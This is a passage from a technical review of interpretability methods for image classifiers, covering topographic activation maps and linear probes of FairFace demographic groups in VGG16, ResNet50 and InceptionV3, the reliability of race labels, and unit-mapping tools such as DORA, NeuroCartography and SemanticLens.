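Krug gives three reasons to think the patterns are not due to chance. The colours are stronger for the real groups than for the random ones, the real groups differ more from each other, and their maps generally have higher size-weighted convexity. The first two contrasts are clearer in the deeper layer. She calls the patterns "significant", as do Krug and colleagues in the workshop paper, but neither text reports a formal statistical test.

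The convexity scores add little to the argument from colour. The random groups are paler because they share the real groups' colour scale, so fewer of their pixels are strong enough to count as part of a region. This tends to lower their scores. The layout probably also favours the real groups, because the larger differences between them have more influence on the distances between units.

Stronger colours are also weak evidence of a large difference. Suppose a unit's activation varies between images with a standard deviation of 1. The average over 500 random images then has a standard deviation of about 0.045. A real difference of 0.2 between two groups would be easy to distinguish from chance, even though the two groups' activations for individual faces would overlap almost completely.

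For people over 70, the baseline is probably too lenient. With 106 different images, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.097, more than twice the figure for 500. Some of the strong colour in this group could therefore be due to chance, even if larger random groups don't show it. A fairer comparison would match each real group with random groups of the same size.

Even a fair comparison would show only that the groups of photographs differ, not whether the difference comes from the faces or from something else in the pictures, such as the lighting or background.

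### What the FairFace labels record

FairFace's labels are other people's judgements of appearance. Kärkkäinen and Joo had three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judge the race, gender and age group of each face. They accepted a label if at least two workers agreed. If all three disagreed, they asked three more workers and discarded the image if there was still no agreement. They then trained a classifier on the accepted labels and rechecked by hand the images where its prediction differed from the label.

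This procedure makes the labels more consistent, but discarding disputed images removes faces that are hard to place. The recheck also misses errors that the workers and the classifier share. Maps based on FairFace may therefore show cleaner contrasts between groups than maps based on a random sample of photographs would.

Kärkkäinen and Joo based the race labels on the US Census Bureau's categories. They divided some of these further and dropped Native Americans, Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. They acknowledge that researchers often treat Latino as an ethnicity, but they treat it as a race that people can judge from a face. Their own results cast doubt on that choice, because a classifier trained on FairFace recognised only 24.7% of Latino faces in photographs from other sources, compared with 37.6% of Southeast Asian and 92.8% of White faces. Latino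 and Southeast Asian, the labels that were hardest to predict, are also two of the three groups that look alike in VGG16's deep layer.

To keep White faces from dominating the dataset, Kärkkäinen and Joo stopped sampling from the United States and European countries once they had enough White faces from there. Groups with different race labels may therefore also differ in where their photographs were taken.

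*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) uses the term "observed race" for these labels. Observed race can differ from how people identify themselves, what they enter on official forms and how they believe others see them. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) writes "white-annotated" instead of "white" as a reminder that the labels come from observers. Likewise, the map for Indian faces is a map for faces that observers judged to be Indian.

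The gender and age labels have similar limits. The age labels are based on how old a person looks. Even on FairFace's own test images, Kärkkäinen and Joo's classifier chose the labelled age group about 60% of the time. If the workers often placed people in a neighbouring age band, the averages for neighbouring bands would be more alike. Krug notes that having only two gender labels is restrictive and that the over-70 band covers a wider range of ages than the others, but she still considers FairFace suitable for demonstrating the method.

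Self-declared labels would measure something different, and they have their own problems. *UFPR-PEs* (2026) pairs videos of Brazilian politicians with the race or colour they declared in official records, but cautions that electoral quotas and public funding rules may influence those declarations.

### How consistent the race labels are

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether race labels are consistent across face datasets. They trained a classifier on each of four datasets, including FairFace, and compared the classifiers' predictions for the same faces. For this comparison, they merged FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian labels. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

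| Race label | Agreement on FairFace images | Average over the four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| South Asian | 0.60 | 0.645 |
| Asian | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| White | 0.44 | 0.615 |

FairFace's White faces had the lowest agreement of any category in any of the datasets. Khan and Fu then collected 27 to 49 photographs for each of eight ethnic groups. Agreement was 0.94 for Icelanders but 0.49 for Sardinians, 0.96 for Koreans but 0.47 for Filipinos, and 0.89 for Gambians but 0.58 for Ethiopians. Khan and Fu take this as evidence that the labels partly encode stereotypes. They also argue that agreement on Black faces is high because the datasets include too narrow a range of them.

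This offers another explanation for the unclear map of White faces in VGG16. If the label covers a wide variety of faces, their average may lie close to the overall mean. A narrower label could produce a more distinctive average, so the clearer pattern for Black faces may partly reflect which people the dataset includes. This explanation has not been tested on VGG16, and Khan and Fu did not study the Middle Eastern label, whose map was also unclear. Separate maps for narrower groups, such as northern and southern Europeans, would test it directly.

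## Combined attributes in three ImageNet classifiers

Looking at race, gender and age separately can completely hide a difference. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 4 for women of race A and men of race B, and 2 for men of race A and women of race B. If the four groups are equal in size, the average is 3 for women, for men and for each race. The unit would be white on every map of race or gender, but red or blue on the maps of the four combined groups.

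Intersectional bias appears only, or most strongly, in combinations of attributes. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that infer gender from photographs. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Averages for all women, or for everyone with darker skin, would have understated that gap.

Combining attributes also divides the data into many small groups. Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that this makes it hard to verify whether a model is fair. The 126 combined groups in FairFace's 86,744 training images average 688 images each, but the smallest has 22.

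Krug and Stober examined these groups in VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, using at most 640 images per group. They wanted to tell whether a bias came from the training data or from a network's design, and reasoned that a bias found in all three networks probably came from the data. But a shared result could also be due to convolution, which all three networks use, or to the FairFace photographs.

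### Age, gender and race on the maps

For each network, Krug and Stober show the maps of one layer in a grid, with one map for each combined group and others for merged groups such as all women. The layers are the fourth pooling layer of VGG16, the 14th of ResNet50's 16 blocks and the eighth of InceptionV3's 11 modules.

Age produced the largest differences in all three networks, and neighbouring age bands looked alike. In ResNet50, the change was more noticeable between 50–59 and 60–69. In InceptionV3, the 0–2 and over-70 bands differed more from their nearest neighbours than other bands did. Krug and Stober suspect that the networks respond to wrinkles and other skin texture, and to the round faces and large eyes of infants.

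As in the earlier VGG16 maps, subtracting the mean tends to produce strong colours at both ends of the age range, but it cannot explain a sudden change between neighbouring bands. Noise may add to the contrast for the over-70 band, because its 14 groups contain only 842 images in total.

Gender differences appeared mainly between the ages of 10 and 59. Krug and Stober find this plausible because hairstyles, make-up and facial hair distinguish women from men most clearly at those ages. In VGG16 they saw little difference between genders, with exceptions such as Indian people aged 60–69, among whom activations were higher for men. They conclude that only the more complex networks encode gender.

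That conclusion about VGG16 may be too strong. The colour scale covers all 126 groups, so large age differences make smaller gender differences look pale. The earlier maps of VGG16's fifth pooling layer, which compared only women and men, had clearly stronger colours than maps of random groups. Krug and Stober recognise that one attribute can overshadow another, and suggest studying race separately within each age and gender.

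Differences between race labels depended on age and gender. In VGG16, for example, the maps for men aged 30–39 were very similar across races, while those for men aged 60–69 were easier to tell apart. Maps of race alone could not have shown this. But Krug and Stober report no maps of random groups in this study, so it is unclear how much of the variation among the older men's maps is due to chance.

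### A classifier for 126 groups

To put numbers beside the maps, Krug and Stober used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer while the network itself stays unchanged. If $h$ is the list of activations for an image, the probe calculates a score for each group $k$:

$$s_k=w_k^{\top}h+b_k$$

The probe predicts the group with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights $w_k$ and constants $b_k$. If the probe can then classify images not used in training, weighted sums can extract information about the groups from the layer. Random guessing would be right for one image in 126, or 0.8%.

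Krug and Stober drew at most 128 images from each group and used 90% for training and 10% for validation. A full group had 115 training images and 13 validation images, while the group of 22 images had about 20 and 2.

Some layers have too many activations to train a probe on so little data. The first block of ResNet50 outputs 256 feature maps of 56 by 56 values, so its probe would need 56 × 56 × 256 × 126 = 101,154,816 weights. Krug and Stober therefore reduced each feature map to at most 8 by 8 values by averaging neighbouring values or keeping only every $n$-th one. They trained each probe for 50 passes through the data, randomly switching off a quarter of its inputs and penalising large weights to discourage memorisation.

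Perfect accuracy would be an unreasonable target. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports that even the classifier trained on FairFace itself identifies gender correctly for 94% of faces and the age band for 60%. It identifies race correctly for 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of others. If these errors were independent, it would get all three labels right for about 53% of White faces and 43% of others.

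### Why accuracy rises and falls across the layers

In VGG16, the probes' accuracy rose from the input to the fourth pooling layer and then fell towards the output. In ResNet50, it rose until the last block and then fell. In InceptionV3, training accuracy was very high in every layer except the input and the last two. Validation accuracy was far below training accuracy in all three networks. Krug and Stober conclude that the layers encode biases, but not in a form general enough for a linear classifier to separate the groups reliably.

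Given the size of the probes, a large gap between training and validation accuracy is expected. There are at most about 13,700 training images, rather than the 14,490 that full groups would provide, because the over-70 groups are small. If a layer supplies more values per image than there are training images, and no image's list of values is a weighted sum of the others, some set of probe weights will fit any labels, even random ones. High training accuracy in such a layer is therefore not evidence that the layer encodes race, gender or age.

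The number of values per image also changes from layer to layer. The table gives the figures for VGG16, assuming the smallest whole-number step that reduces each grid to 8 by 8 or less:

| VGG16 layer | Values per image | Weights in the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 192 | 24,192 |
| Pooling layer 1 | 4,096 | 516,096 |
| Pooling layer 2 | 8,192 | 1,032,192 |
| Pooling layer 3 | 12,544 | 1,580,544 |
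| Pooling layer 4 | 25,088 | 3,161,088 |
| Pooling layer 5 | 25,088 | 3,161,088 |
| First fully connected layer | 4,096 | 516,096 |
| Output | 1,000 | 126,000 |

The probes did best at the fourth pooling layer, which has the most values. On the same assumption, ResNet50 peaks at 100,352 values in the last three blocks and then drops to 2,048. In InceptionV3, the three layers without very high training accuracy are the only ones with fewer than 9,000 values.

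So the rise and fall in accuracy may partly reflect the number of values the probe received. The input probe would have received only a thumbnail of 8 by 8 pixels in three colours, so its failure does not mean that the original photographs lack linear information about the groups. But the number of values cannot fully explain the pattern. Accuracy was lower at VGG16's fifth pooling layer than at its fourth, although both supply the same number of values. InceptionV3's best layer also supplies fewer values than the three modules after it.

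Krug and Stober ruled out having trained the probes for too long, because validation accuracy never declined after a peak. But a probe with too many weights can memorise its training images without that decline.

In VGG16's early layers, shrinking the feature maps by averaging gave clearly lower training accuracy than keeping every $n$-th value, but slightly higher validation accuracy. Krug and Stober infer that averaging removes more information. Much of what it removed in these layers must have been detail that helped the probe memorise particular images, since validation accuracy did not fall.

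Validation accuracy is more informative, and even a low value can be evidence of encoding. If every group had 13 validation images, there would be 1,638 in total, and guessing would get about 13 right, give or take 4. A probe that got 33 right would be only 2% accurate, but chance would be very unlikely to explain that result.

### What a successful probe would establish

Even good validation accuracy would not show that a network had learned to represent the attributes. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated data with two known underlying factors and fed the data through networks of different widths. At a width of about 100, a linear readout recovered the factors almost perfectly even from a network with random weights, because some weighted sum of enough varied features will approximate almost any smooth quantity.

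Kutluozen and colleagues propose also measuring the reverse, which is how much of the variation in the activations the factors can predict. In the widest simulated networks, the factors predicted 99% of the variation after training with a penalty on large weights, 78% after training without it and about 20% with random weights. In all three cases, the activations predicted the factors almost perfectly. In six vision transformers, a newer type of image network, they found more structure than random features would produce, but the factors they tested did not dominate the activations.

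Topographic maps also work in this reverse direction, from the group to the activations. But averaging removes the variation within each group, so the maps cannot show what share of the total variation the groups account for. That share would be easy to calculate from the same activations and useful to report alongside the maps.

Krug and Stober do not report results for a network with random weights, which would be a natural control for the face probes. Sirotkin (2022) included a random model in a layer-by-layer study of image networks. Several biases involving race, alone or combined with gender, appeared in the second and third blocks of every model except the random one. Those tests differ from a 126-way probe, but they suggest that training on ImageNet has an effect that architecture alone does not.

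Krug and Stober argue that a non-linear classifier could probably exploit the encoded biases from almost any layer, but they did not test this. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) provides some support from chest X-ray models, where non-linear probes still recovered some demographic information after the researchers removed the linear part. A non-linear classifier for 126 groups of faces could memorise its training images even more easily than a linear one, so it would need more images per group.

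### How many images are behind the errors

For one layer of each network, Krug and Stober list ten of the probe's most frequent errors and use them to work out which groups the network represents alike. The errors are on training images. The listed rates are small, and group sizes make it possible to convert many of them into numbers of images:

| Network | True group | Probe's answer | Error rate | Images |
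|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Indian men, 60–69 | Indian men, over 70 | 15.65% | 18 of 115 |
| VGG16 | Latino Hispanic men, over 70 | Indian men, over 70 | 13.04% | 3 of 23, or a multiple such as 6 of 46 |
| VGG16 | White men, over 70 | Indian men, over 70 | 5.97% | 4 of 67 |
| ResNet50 | White men, 30–39 | White men, 20–29 | 4.35% | 5 of 115 |
| ResNet50 | Latino Hispanic men, 40–49 | White men, 40–49 | 3.48% | 4 of 115 |
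| InceptionV3 | Latino Hispanic men, 30–39 | Latino Hispanic men, 40–49 | 6.09% | 7 of 115 |
| InceptionV3 | Indian men, over 70 | Latino Hispanic men, 40–49 | 1.85% | 1 of 54 or 2 of 108 |

Ranking errors by rate favours small groups. One error among 54 images ranks above two among 115, which is partly why the over-70 groups appear so often in the lists.

The VGG16 list has the best-supported pattern. In six of its ten errors, the probe mistook another group for "Indian men over 70". These six errors involve at least 43 images, which is a lot for a group with only 54 or 108 training images. Krug and Stober suggest that this group's activations resemble those of several others. It could also be that this one probe happened to give the answer too readily. Training more probes on new random samples would distinguish the two explanations. Krug and Stober also write that Southeast Asian faces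 were mistaken for this group, but none of the ten listed errors shows this.

The ResNet50 list contains only 40 images. Krug and Stober observe that most of the race errors affect Latino Hispanic faces, which the probe classified as White, Indian or Middle Eastern, but this observation is based on five kinds of error with four images each. For InceptionV3, they describe "Latino Hispanic men aged 40–49" as a particularly common wrong answer, based on 18 to 20 images. A different random sample could easily change which groups appear in either list.

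The probe's errors suggest that VGG16's activations carry information about gender, although Krug and Stober saw little gender difference on its maps. If the probe's wrong answers were picked at random from the other 125 groups, 90% would have the wrong age band, 86% the wrong race and 50% the wrong gender. Only one of the errors listed for VGG16 has the wrong gender. Of the ten listed for ResNet50, seven have the wrong age band, eight the wrong race and none the wrong gender. These lists include only the most frequent errors, so counting every error would give a firmer answer.

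Validation errors would be a better basis for all these comparisons, because the probe could not have memorised those images. But a full group has only 13 validation images, so a single error changes the group's error rate by 7.7 percentage points. Repeating the split many times and adding up the errors across splits would help.

### Where the maps and the probe disagree

Krug and Stober use the maps to explain the probe's errors, and the maps are sometimes consistent with those errors. In VGG16, the maps for Indian people aged 60–69 and over 70 resemble each other more for men than for women, and the probe confused these two age groups more often for men. In ResNet50 and InceptionV3, most age errors were off by one age band, which fits the gradual change on the maps.

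Other errors are not reflected in the maps. The VGG16 probe classified four White men over 70 as Indian men over 70, although Krug and Stober did not find the two groups' maps especially similar. They also found no clear reason in ResNet50's maps for the confusion over Latino Hispanic faces.

For InceptionV3, they suggest that Latino Hispanic faces lie close to the average of several similar groups. They describe the map for Latino Hispanic men aged 40–49 as similar to those for women, for ages 20–59, and for White and Middle Eastern faces, and say this agrees with most of the errors that mistake other groups for this one. Of the five kinds of error, only those involving Latino Hispanic men aged 30–39 and Middle Eastern men aged 50–59 clearly fit that description. The other three involve Black men in their thirties and two groups over 70.

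The maps and the probe can disagree because they use different information. A topographic map reduces each feature map to its average over a group. The probe works with individual images and up to 64 positions in each feature map, and it can give a large weight to a difference too small to see on the topographic map. Also, the probe's training errors are the few images it failed to memorise, which may be unusual for their groups and so poorly represented by the group average.

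A better test would measure how similar the activation profiles are for all 7,875 pairs of groups and check whether the probe confuses the most similar pairs most often on validation images. Explaining selected errors after the fact is a weaker test, because one can usually find some resemblance among 126 maps.

Krug and Stober report that the networks tend to confuse Latino Hispanic, White, Indian and Middle Eastern faces. In the earlier VGG16 maps, which came from a different layer, Latino Hispanic faces instead resembled East Asian and Southeast Asian ones. The labels may contribute to the new pattern, since people and a classifier trained on FairFace also had trouble identifying Latino faces.

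### Clustering and vision transformers

Krug and Stober also studied combined attributes with Florian Röhrbein of Chemnitz University of Technology, in *Intersectional Bias Quantification in Facial Image Processing with Pre-Trained ImageNet Classifiers*, which analyses the activations by clustering. TU Chemnitz's *News* (2025) reports that it was presented at the neural networks conference IJCNN in Rome in July 2025. Krug and Stober cite it as also finding that ImageNet classifiers encode age strongly, whatever their architecture.

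Clustering is a useful check because it groups activations without using the labels, so it cannot overfit to them as a probe can. The studies' agreement is still not independent confirmation, because they share two of three researchers and both use classifiers trained on ImageNet.

Krug and Stober planned to examine networks trained on other data and to include vision transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information between them. Each patch has a list of activations, so one could treat each position in the list as a unit with a grid of values, much like a feature map. The publication list *Valerie Krug* on csauthors.net includes the two face studies for 2025 but no study of transformers.

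Other researchers have used different methods to look for social bias in transformers. Tsurumi and Beretta (2025), in *Social Bias in Vision Transformers*, compared ten transformers by measuring which concepts each represents close together. They found associations between gender and career, and biases involving combinations of gender and race. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* found less bias in larger models than in smaller ones, and less in models trained to distinguish between images than in models trained to generate them. These studies show that image transformers can be biased as well as convolutional networks, but they do not test whether age outweighs race and gender.

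*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) compared age with gender in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It looked for attention heads, small components of a transformer layer, that contribute to biased predictions of people's occupations. Switching off four heads reduced a measure of gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362 and slightly improved accuracy. Switching off a matched set of random heads did not have this effect. The results for age were weaker and less consistent, which suggests that information about age is spread more widely through the model.

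If the same is true of convolutional networks, it could help explain why age dominates the topographic maps, because an attribute that slightly changes many units colours a large area, while one that strongly changes only a few is easy to miss. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) uses FairFace to find individual features that respond to social attributes. A limitation stated in the paper is that the method assumes a small set of features can isolate each attribute. The CLIP results suggest that this assumption may hold better for gender than for age.

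It is also unclear whether switching to transformers reduces bias. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compared networks that detect attempts to fool face recognition, for example with a printed photograph. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet had smaller differences in error between ethnic groups than a small ResNet trained on the same data. But a transformer trained from scratch had an error rate 3.3 times as high for one ethnic group as for another. Architecture and prior training therefore need separate tests, which could begin with maps of several transformers trained on different data.

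## Arranging units by what they detect, or during training

The Magdeburg layouts place units by their average responses to groups of inputs chosen in advance. If nobody separates photographs with watermarks from those without, a unit that detects watermarks may never stand out. Some methods avoid this problem by placing units according to the inputs that activate them most strongly. Another approach changes the training so that neighbouring units respond similarly.

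### How DORA compares units

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, look for units that have learned something irrelevant to the network's task, such as text stamped on a photograph. They assume that such a unit will differ from most others in its layer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect several inputs that strongly activate each unit. Real images come from splitting a dataset into blocks and taking the most activating image from each block. Synthetic images start as random noise, which an algorithm adjusts step by step to raise the unit's activation.
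2. Run every unit's images through the network and use the activations to compute a distance between each pair of units.
3. Project the units onto a plane with UMAP.
4. Run an outlier detector on the distances and inspect the images of the units it flags.

Representing a unit with a single image could mislead. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the photograph that most activates the output for "Siberian husky" belongs to the category "dogsled". Real images can also fail to show what a unit detects if the dataset doesn't contain it. One unit in CLIP, the model that matches images with text, responds to Star Wars, but the ImageNet photographs that activate it most do not show this. Synthetic images avoid this problem and require no access to the training data.

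The distance depends on how two units respond to each other's images. Let $\mu_j^i$ be the average activation of unit $j$ on the images collected for unit $i$. Each set of images gives a pair of averages:

$$r_{ij}=(\mu_i^i,\ \mu_j^i)\qquad\qquad r_{ji}=(\mu_i^j,\ \mu_j^j)$$

The Extreme-Activation distance is then

$$d(i,j)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\cos(r_{ij},r_{ji})}{2}}$$

Suppose unit $i$'s images activate $i$ at 10 and $j$ at 8, and unit $j$'s images activate $i$ at 7 and $j$ at 10. The cosine between the pairs (10, 8) and (7, 10) is 0.96, and the distance is 0.14. If neither unit responded to the other's images, the pairs would be (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the distance would be 0.71. A second version, which Bykov and colleagues call layer-wise, replaces each pair with the average activations of every unit in the layer.

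To check the distances against human judgement, they compared those between output units with distances between the category names in a dictionary-like database and in a language model. Across eight ImageNet classifiers, the layer-wise distance had an average correlation with these references of 0.50 using real images and 0.40 using synthetic ones. A distance based on ordinary correlation across images reached 0.43. The synthetic version needs no data, but it does not match human judgement more closely.

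They also trained a network on 200 categories of photographs and ten handwritten digits, and tested whether outlier detectors could pick out the ten digit outputs. With the detector they later used on real networks, the layer-wise synthetic distance scored 0.87 and ordinary correlation scored 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But averaged over five detectors, ordinary correlation did slightly better, scoring 0.80 against 0.76 for the synthetic distance.

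### Watermark detectors in ImageNet classifiers

Bykov and colleagues applied DORA to the last feature layer of several trained networks, which developers often reuse for new tasks. The user sets the share of units to flag, so the detector reports outliers even in a faultless network.

| Network | Units in the layer | Units flagged | Artefact detectors identified among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | Unit 154, Chinese characters |
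| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | Units 397, 484, 806 and 1131, Chinese characters |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | Unit 768, Chinese characters |
| DenseNet121, higher share | 1,024 | 35 | Unit 427, Latin text, as well |

ImageNet has no category for watermarks, but some of its photographs have them. To confirm what the units detect, the researchers took 998 ImageNet images and made a copy of each with a random string of characters pasted on. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked image activates a unit more than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Unit 154 of ResNet18 reached an AUC of 0.94 for Chinese characters. Its neighbours on the map were also sensitive to these characters, although the detector had not flagged those units.

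There is some evidence that these units affect decisions. When the researchers fed the synthetic images for unit 154 and its neighbours back into ResNet18, it mostly classified them as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". Earlier work had linked Chinese watermarks to the "carton" category. But these images are extreme patterns made to activate the units, so an ordinary watermark on a photograph could have a much weaker effect.

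To test whether the detectors survive transfer to a new task, Bykov and colleagues retrained all the weights of DenseNet121 on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Unit 427's AUC for Latin text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. Unit 768 also kept its sensitivity to Chinese characters, and both units remained outliers. The experiment covered only one network and one new task. It measured the units' responses to text pasted onto everyday photographs, so it does not establish whether the surviving detectors influenced any diagnosis.

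In the image half of a CLIP model, DORA flagged 6 of 2,048 units as outliers. The strongest outlier detected white backgrounds, while the others seemed to respond to rare but natural subjects, so an outlier is not necessarily a fault. The researchers found more sensitive content by browsing clusters on the map, including one for pornographic images and another for several Asian countries.

Bykov and colleagues warn that DORA can miss an artefact that affects many units, because it would no longer be unusual. This seriously limits its use for finding social bias. If age slightly affects many units, as its dominance on the Magdeburg face maps suggests, none of those units might be outliers.

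### NeuroCartography and the units that fire together

In *NeuroCartography*, Park, Das and colleagues (2021) had already noticed isolated watermark units in InceptionV1, using a different idea of similarity. Their system uses one measure to group units that detect the same thing and another to place units on the map.

To group units, the method finds the 200 images out of 1.2 million that most activate each one. The similarity of two units is the number of images they share divided by the number of distinct images in their two sets combined, so two units with 100 images in common score 100/300, or 0.33. A second stage checks whether the units are active at the same positions within the images. This separates, for example, car detectors from road detectors, which often respond to the same photographs.

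The map instead brings together units that respond to things that occur together, such as dog faces and dog tails. For each image, the system lists the units that have it among their top 200, shuffles the list and takes adjacent units as related pairs. It then learns a vector $V_i$ for each unit by minimising

$$J=-\sum_{(i,j)}\Big[\log\sigma(V_i\cdot V_j)+\sum_{m=1}^{10}\log\sigma(-V_i\cdot V_m)+\sum_{m=1}^{10}\log\sigma(-V_j\cdot V_m)\Big]$$

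Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and each $m$ is a randomly drawn unit. The first term pulls the vectors of related units together, and the other terms push the vectors of random units away. UMAP then projects the vectors onto a plane. Sampling pairs avoids comparing every unit with every other, so the system can put units from all the main layers on one map.

A few units lay very far from the rest. Their example images showed watermarks, and the nearest neighbours of one of them, unit 337 in the layer mixed5b, were also watermark units. Park and colleagues explain that a watermark can appear on a picture of anything, so these units are often active together but not consistently active with units for dogs or cars. The example images and neighbours they checked support this description of what the units detect, but don't show whether the units change any prediction.

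Park and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the groups of units. They showed 244 online workers the example images of six units at a time, usually five from one group and one intruder. Workers mistakenly included the intruder in 11.8% of cases for the system's groups and in 6.1% for groups the researchers had picked by hand. With six random units, the corresponding error rate was 30.6%. These results support the grouping, but the study did not test whether people can read the map or use it to find a bias.

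### SemanticLens and a second model as judge

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use another trained model, CLIP, to compare units. For each unit, they collect about 30 images that strongly activate it and crop each image to the part that matters for the activation. CLIP turns each crop into a list of numbers, and they average the lists. The similarity of two units is the cosine similarity of their averages. UMAP can then draw the units as a map.

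CLIP represents text in the same space as images, so users can search for units by typing a word. Searching for "person" in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet turned up one unit that detects hijabs and another that detects dark skin. The dark-skin unit contributes to the prediction "steel drum". Dreyer and colleagues find such links by calculating relevance scores, which estimate how much each unit contributes to a particular prediction.

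A text search finds only concepts that someone thinks to search for. To find unexpected ones, the researchers labelled the units from a prepared list of concepts and then inspected important units that matched nothing on the list. For the category "ox", these included units for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. Many of the training photographs show farmers ploughing with oxen, which explains the connection. The unit for Indian people was also highly relevant to "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw".

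Dreyer and colleagues tested the ox finding on generated pictures that contained the suspected cues but no ox. They compared the network's "ox" scores on these pictures with its scores on real ox photographs. When the pictures contained only one cue (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart), the AUC stayed above 0.98, meaning that the real ox photographs almost always scored higher. When all three cues appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for over half of these pictures.

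This is stronger confirmation than looking at example images, because it measures the network's output. But it does not isolate the effect of the person's appearance, since the combined scene also contains a cart and palm trees. Generating the same scene with people of different appearance would test that effect directly.

The researchers examined 26 categories besides oxen, and in every one the network relied partly on background or spurious features, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

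The researchers also examined a VGG16 trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, using a CLIP model trained on skin images as the judge. The map revealed units for red skin, plasters and rulers. Red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers counted slightly more towards "melanoma". Removing 40 of the layer's 512 units barely reduced the network's sensitivity to these cues. Even after the removal, adding a red tint to images of other skin conditions lowered accuracy by more than 20%. Retraining on images with artificial artefacts reduced the sensitivity much more. A map can therefore reveal a cue without identifying all the units that respond to it.

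A second model also introduces its own measure of similarity. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and a striped fish have similar meanings, but a network that distinguishes the two animals may use them quite differently. If CLIP represents some groups of people poorly, the map may do so too.

### Biases that nobody thought to group by

These three methods define similarity differently, but all found watermark units in networks trained on ImageNet. Maps of group averages could easily miss such units. If watermarks are equally common in photographs of every racial group, a watermark unit has the same average activation for each group and is white on all the maps. If they are more common in one group's photographs, the unit turns red on that group's map, and a reader might think it responds to faces.

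Conversely, a map of what units detect can reveal a unit for dark skin, but it does not show how strongly photographs of different people activate the rest of the layer. Researchers could combine the approaches by using DORA or SemanticLens to find a cue, then sorting images by that cue and computing activation profiles for the new groups. They could also colour a SemanticLens layout with the profiles of the FairFace groups to show a likely meaning for each coloured region.

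Such a combined map would have to omit the Magdeburg group's spreading step, because that step would move an isolated watermark detector next to unrelated units.

### Units with no single right place

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It belongs near both the cat units and the car units, but a map gives it only one position. Park and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroCartography cannot split such a unit.

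Averaging the representations of a unit's example images can give the unit a misleading position. Suppose SemanticLens represents cat faces as (1, 0) and car fronts as (0, 1). A unit whose example images are half cat faces and half car fronts has an average of (0.5, 0.5). Its cosine similarity to each subject is only 0.71, and its closest neighbours may be units that detect neither.

Dreyer and colleagues measure how polysemantic a unit is by splitting its example images into two clusters and adding up the CLIP vectors in each. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sums, so it is 1 when the sums are perpendicular and 0 when they point the same way. In their user studies, this and two related scores correlated above 0.74 with people's judgements. They found that narrow networks such as ResNet18 tended to have more polysemantic units, and that VGG16, the network in the first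 Magdeburg face studies, contains several.

Layouts based on group averages do not require each unit to detect only one thing, because they compare only the units' responses to the chosen groups. Units that detect several things still make the map harder to interpret. If a region is red for people over 70, its units may respond to wrinkles, but some may also respond to objects that never appear in the face photographs.

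A common explanation for polysemantic units is that networks represent more features than they have units. Each feature then corresponds to a combination of units, and each unit takes part in many features. One response is to map the features instead. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, did this for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary:

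$$a\approx zD$$

Here $a$ is the list of 768 activations for one image patch. The dictionary $D$ has 32,000 rows, each a pattern of 768 values, and $z$ contains the weight of each row. No weight is negative, and at most eight can be above zero for any patch. The rebuilt activations accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the originals.

Fel and colleagues projected the 32,000 dictionary features onto a plane with UMAP and coloured them by their importance for three tasks. Classifying images used features across much of the map, while outlining objects and estimating depth used features in smaller regions. The colouring resembles that of a topographic activation map, but shows differences between tasks instead of groups of people.

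An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns a different dictionary of features each time researchers train it, so a region on one map may have no counterpart on the next. To make the features more stable, Fel and colleagues required every dictionary entry to be a mixture of real activations. Features can also be hard to name. Some respond everywhere except on a particular object, but stop responding when the researchers remove that object from the picture. Someone looking only at the active patches would mistake these for background detectors. The researchers also question the method's assumption that activations are sums of a few nearly independent features.

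### Training neighbouring units to respond alike

Instead of arranging the units afterwards, researchers can fix their positions on a grid before training and encourage neighbours to become similar. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. Topographic training adds a second term:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\tau L_{\text{topo}}$$

The added term $L_{\text{topo}}$ is low when neighbouring units are alike, and $\tau$ sets how much that matters compared with accuracy.

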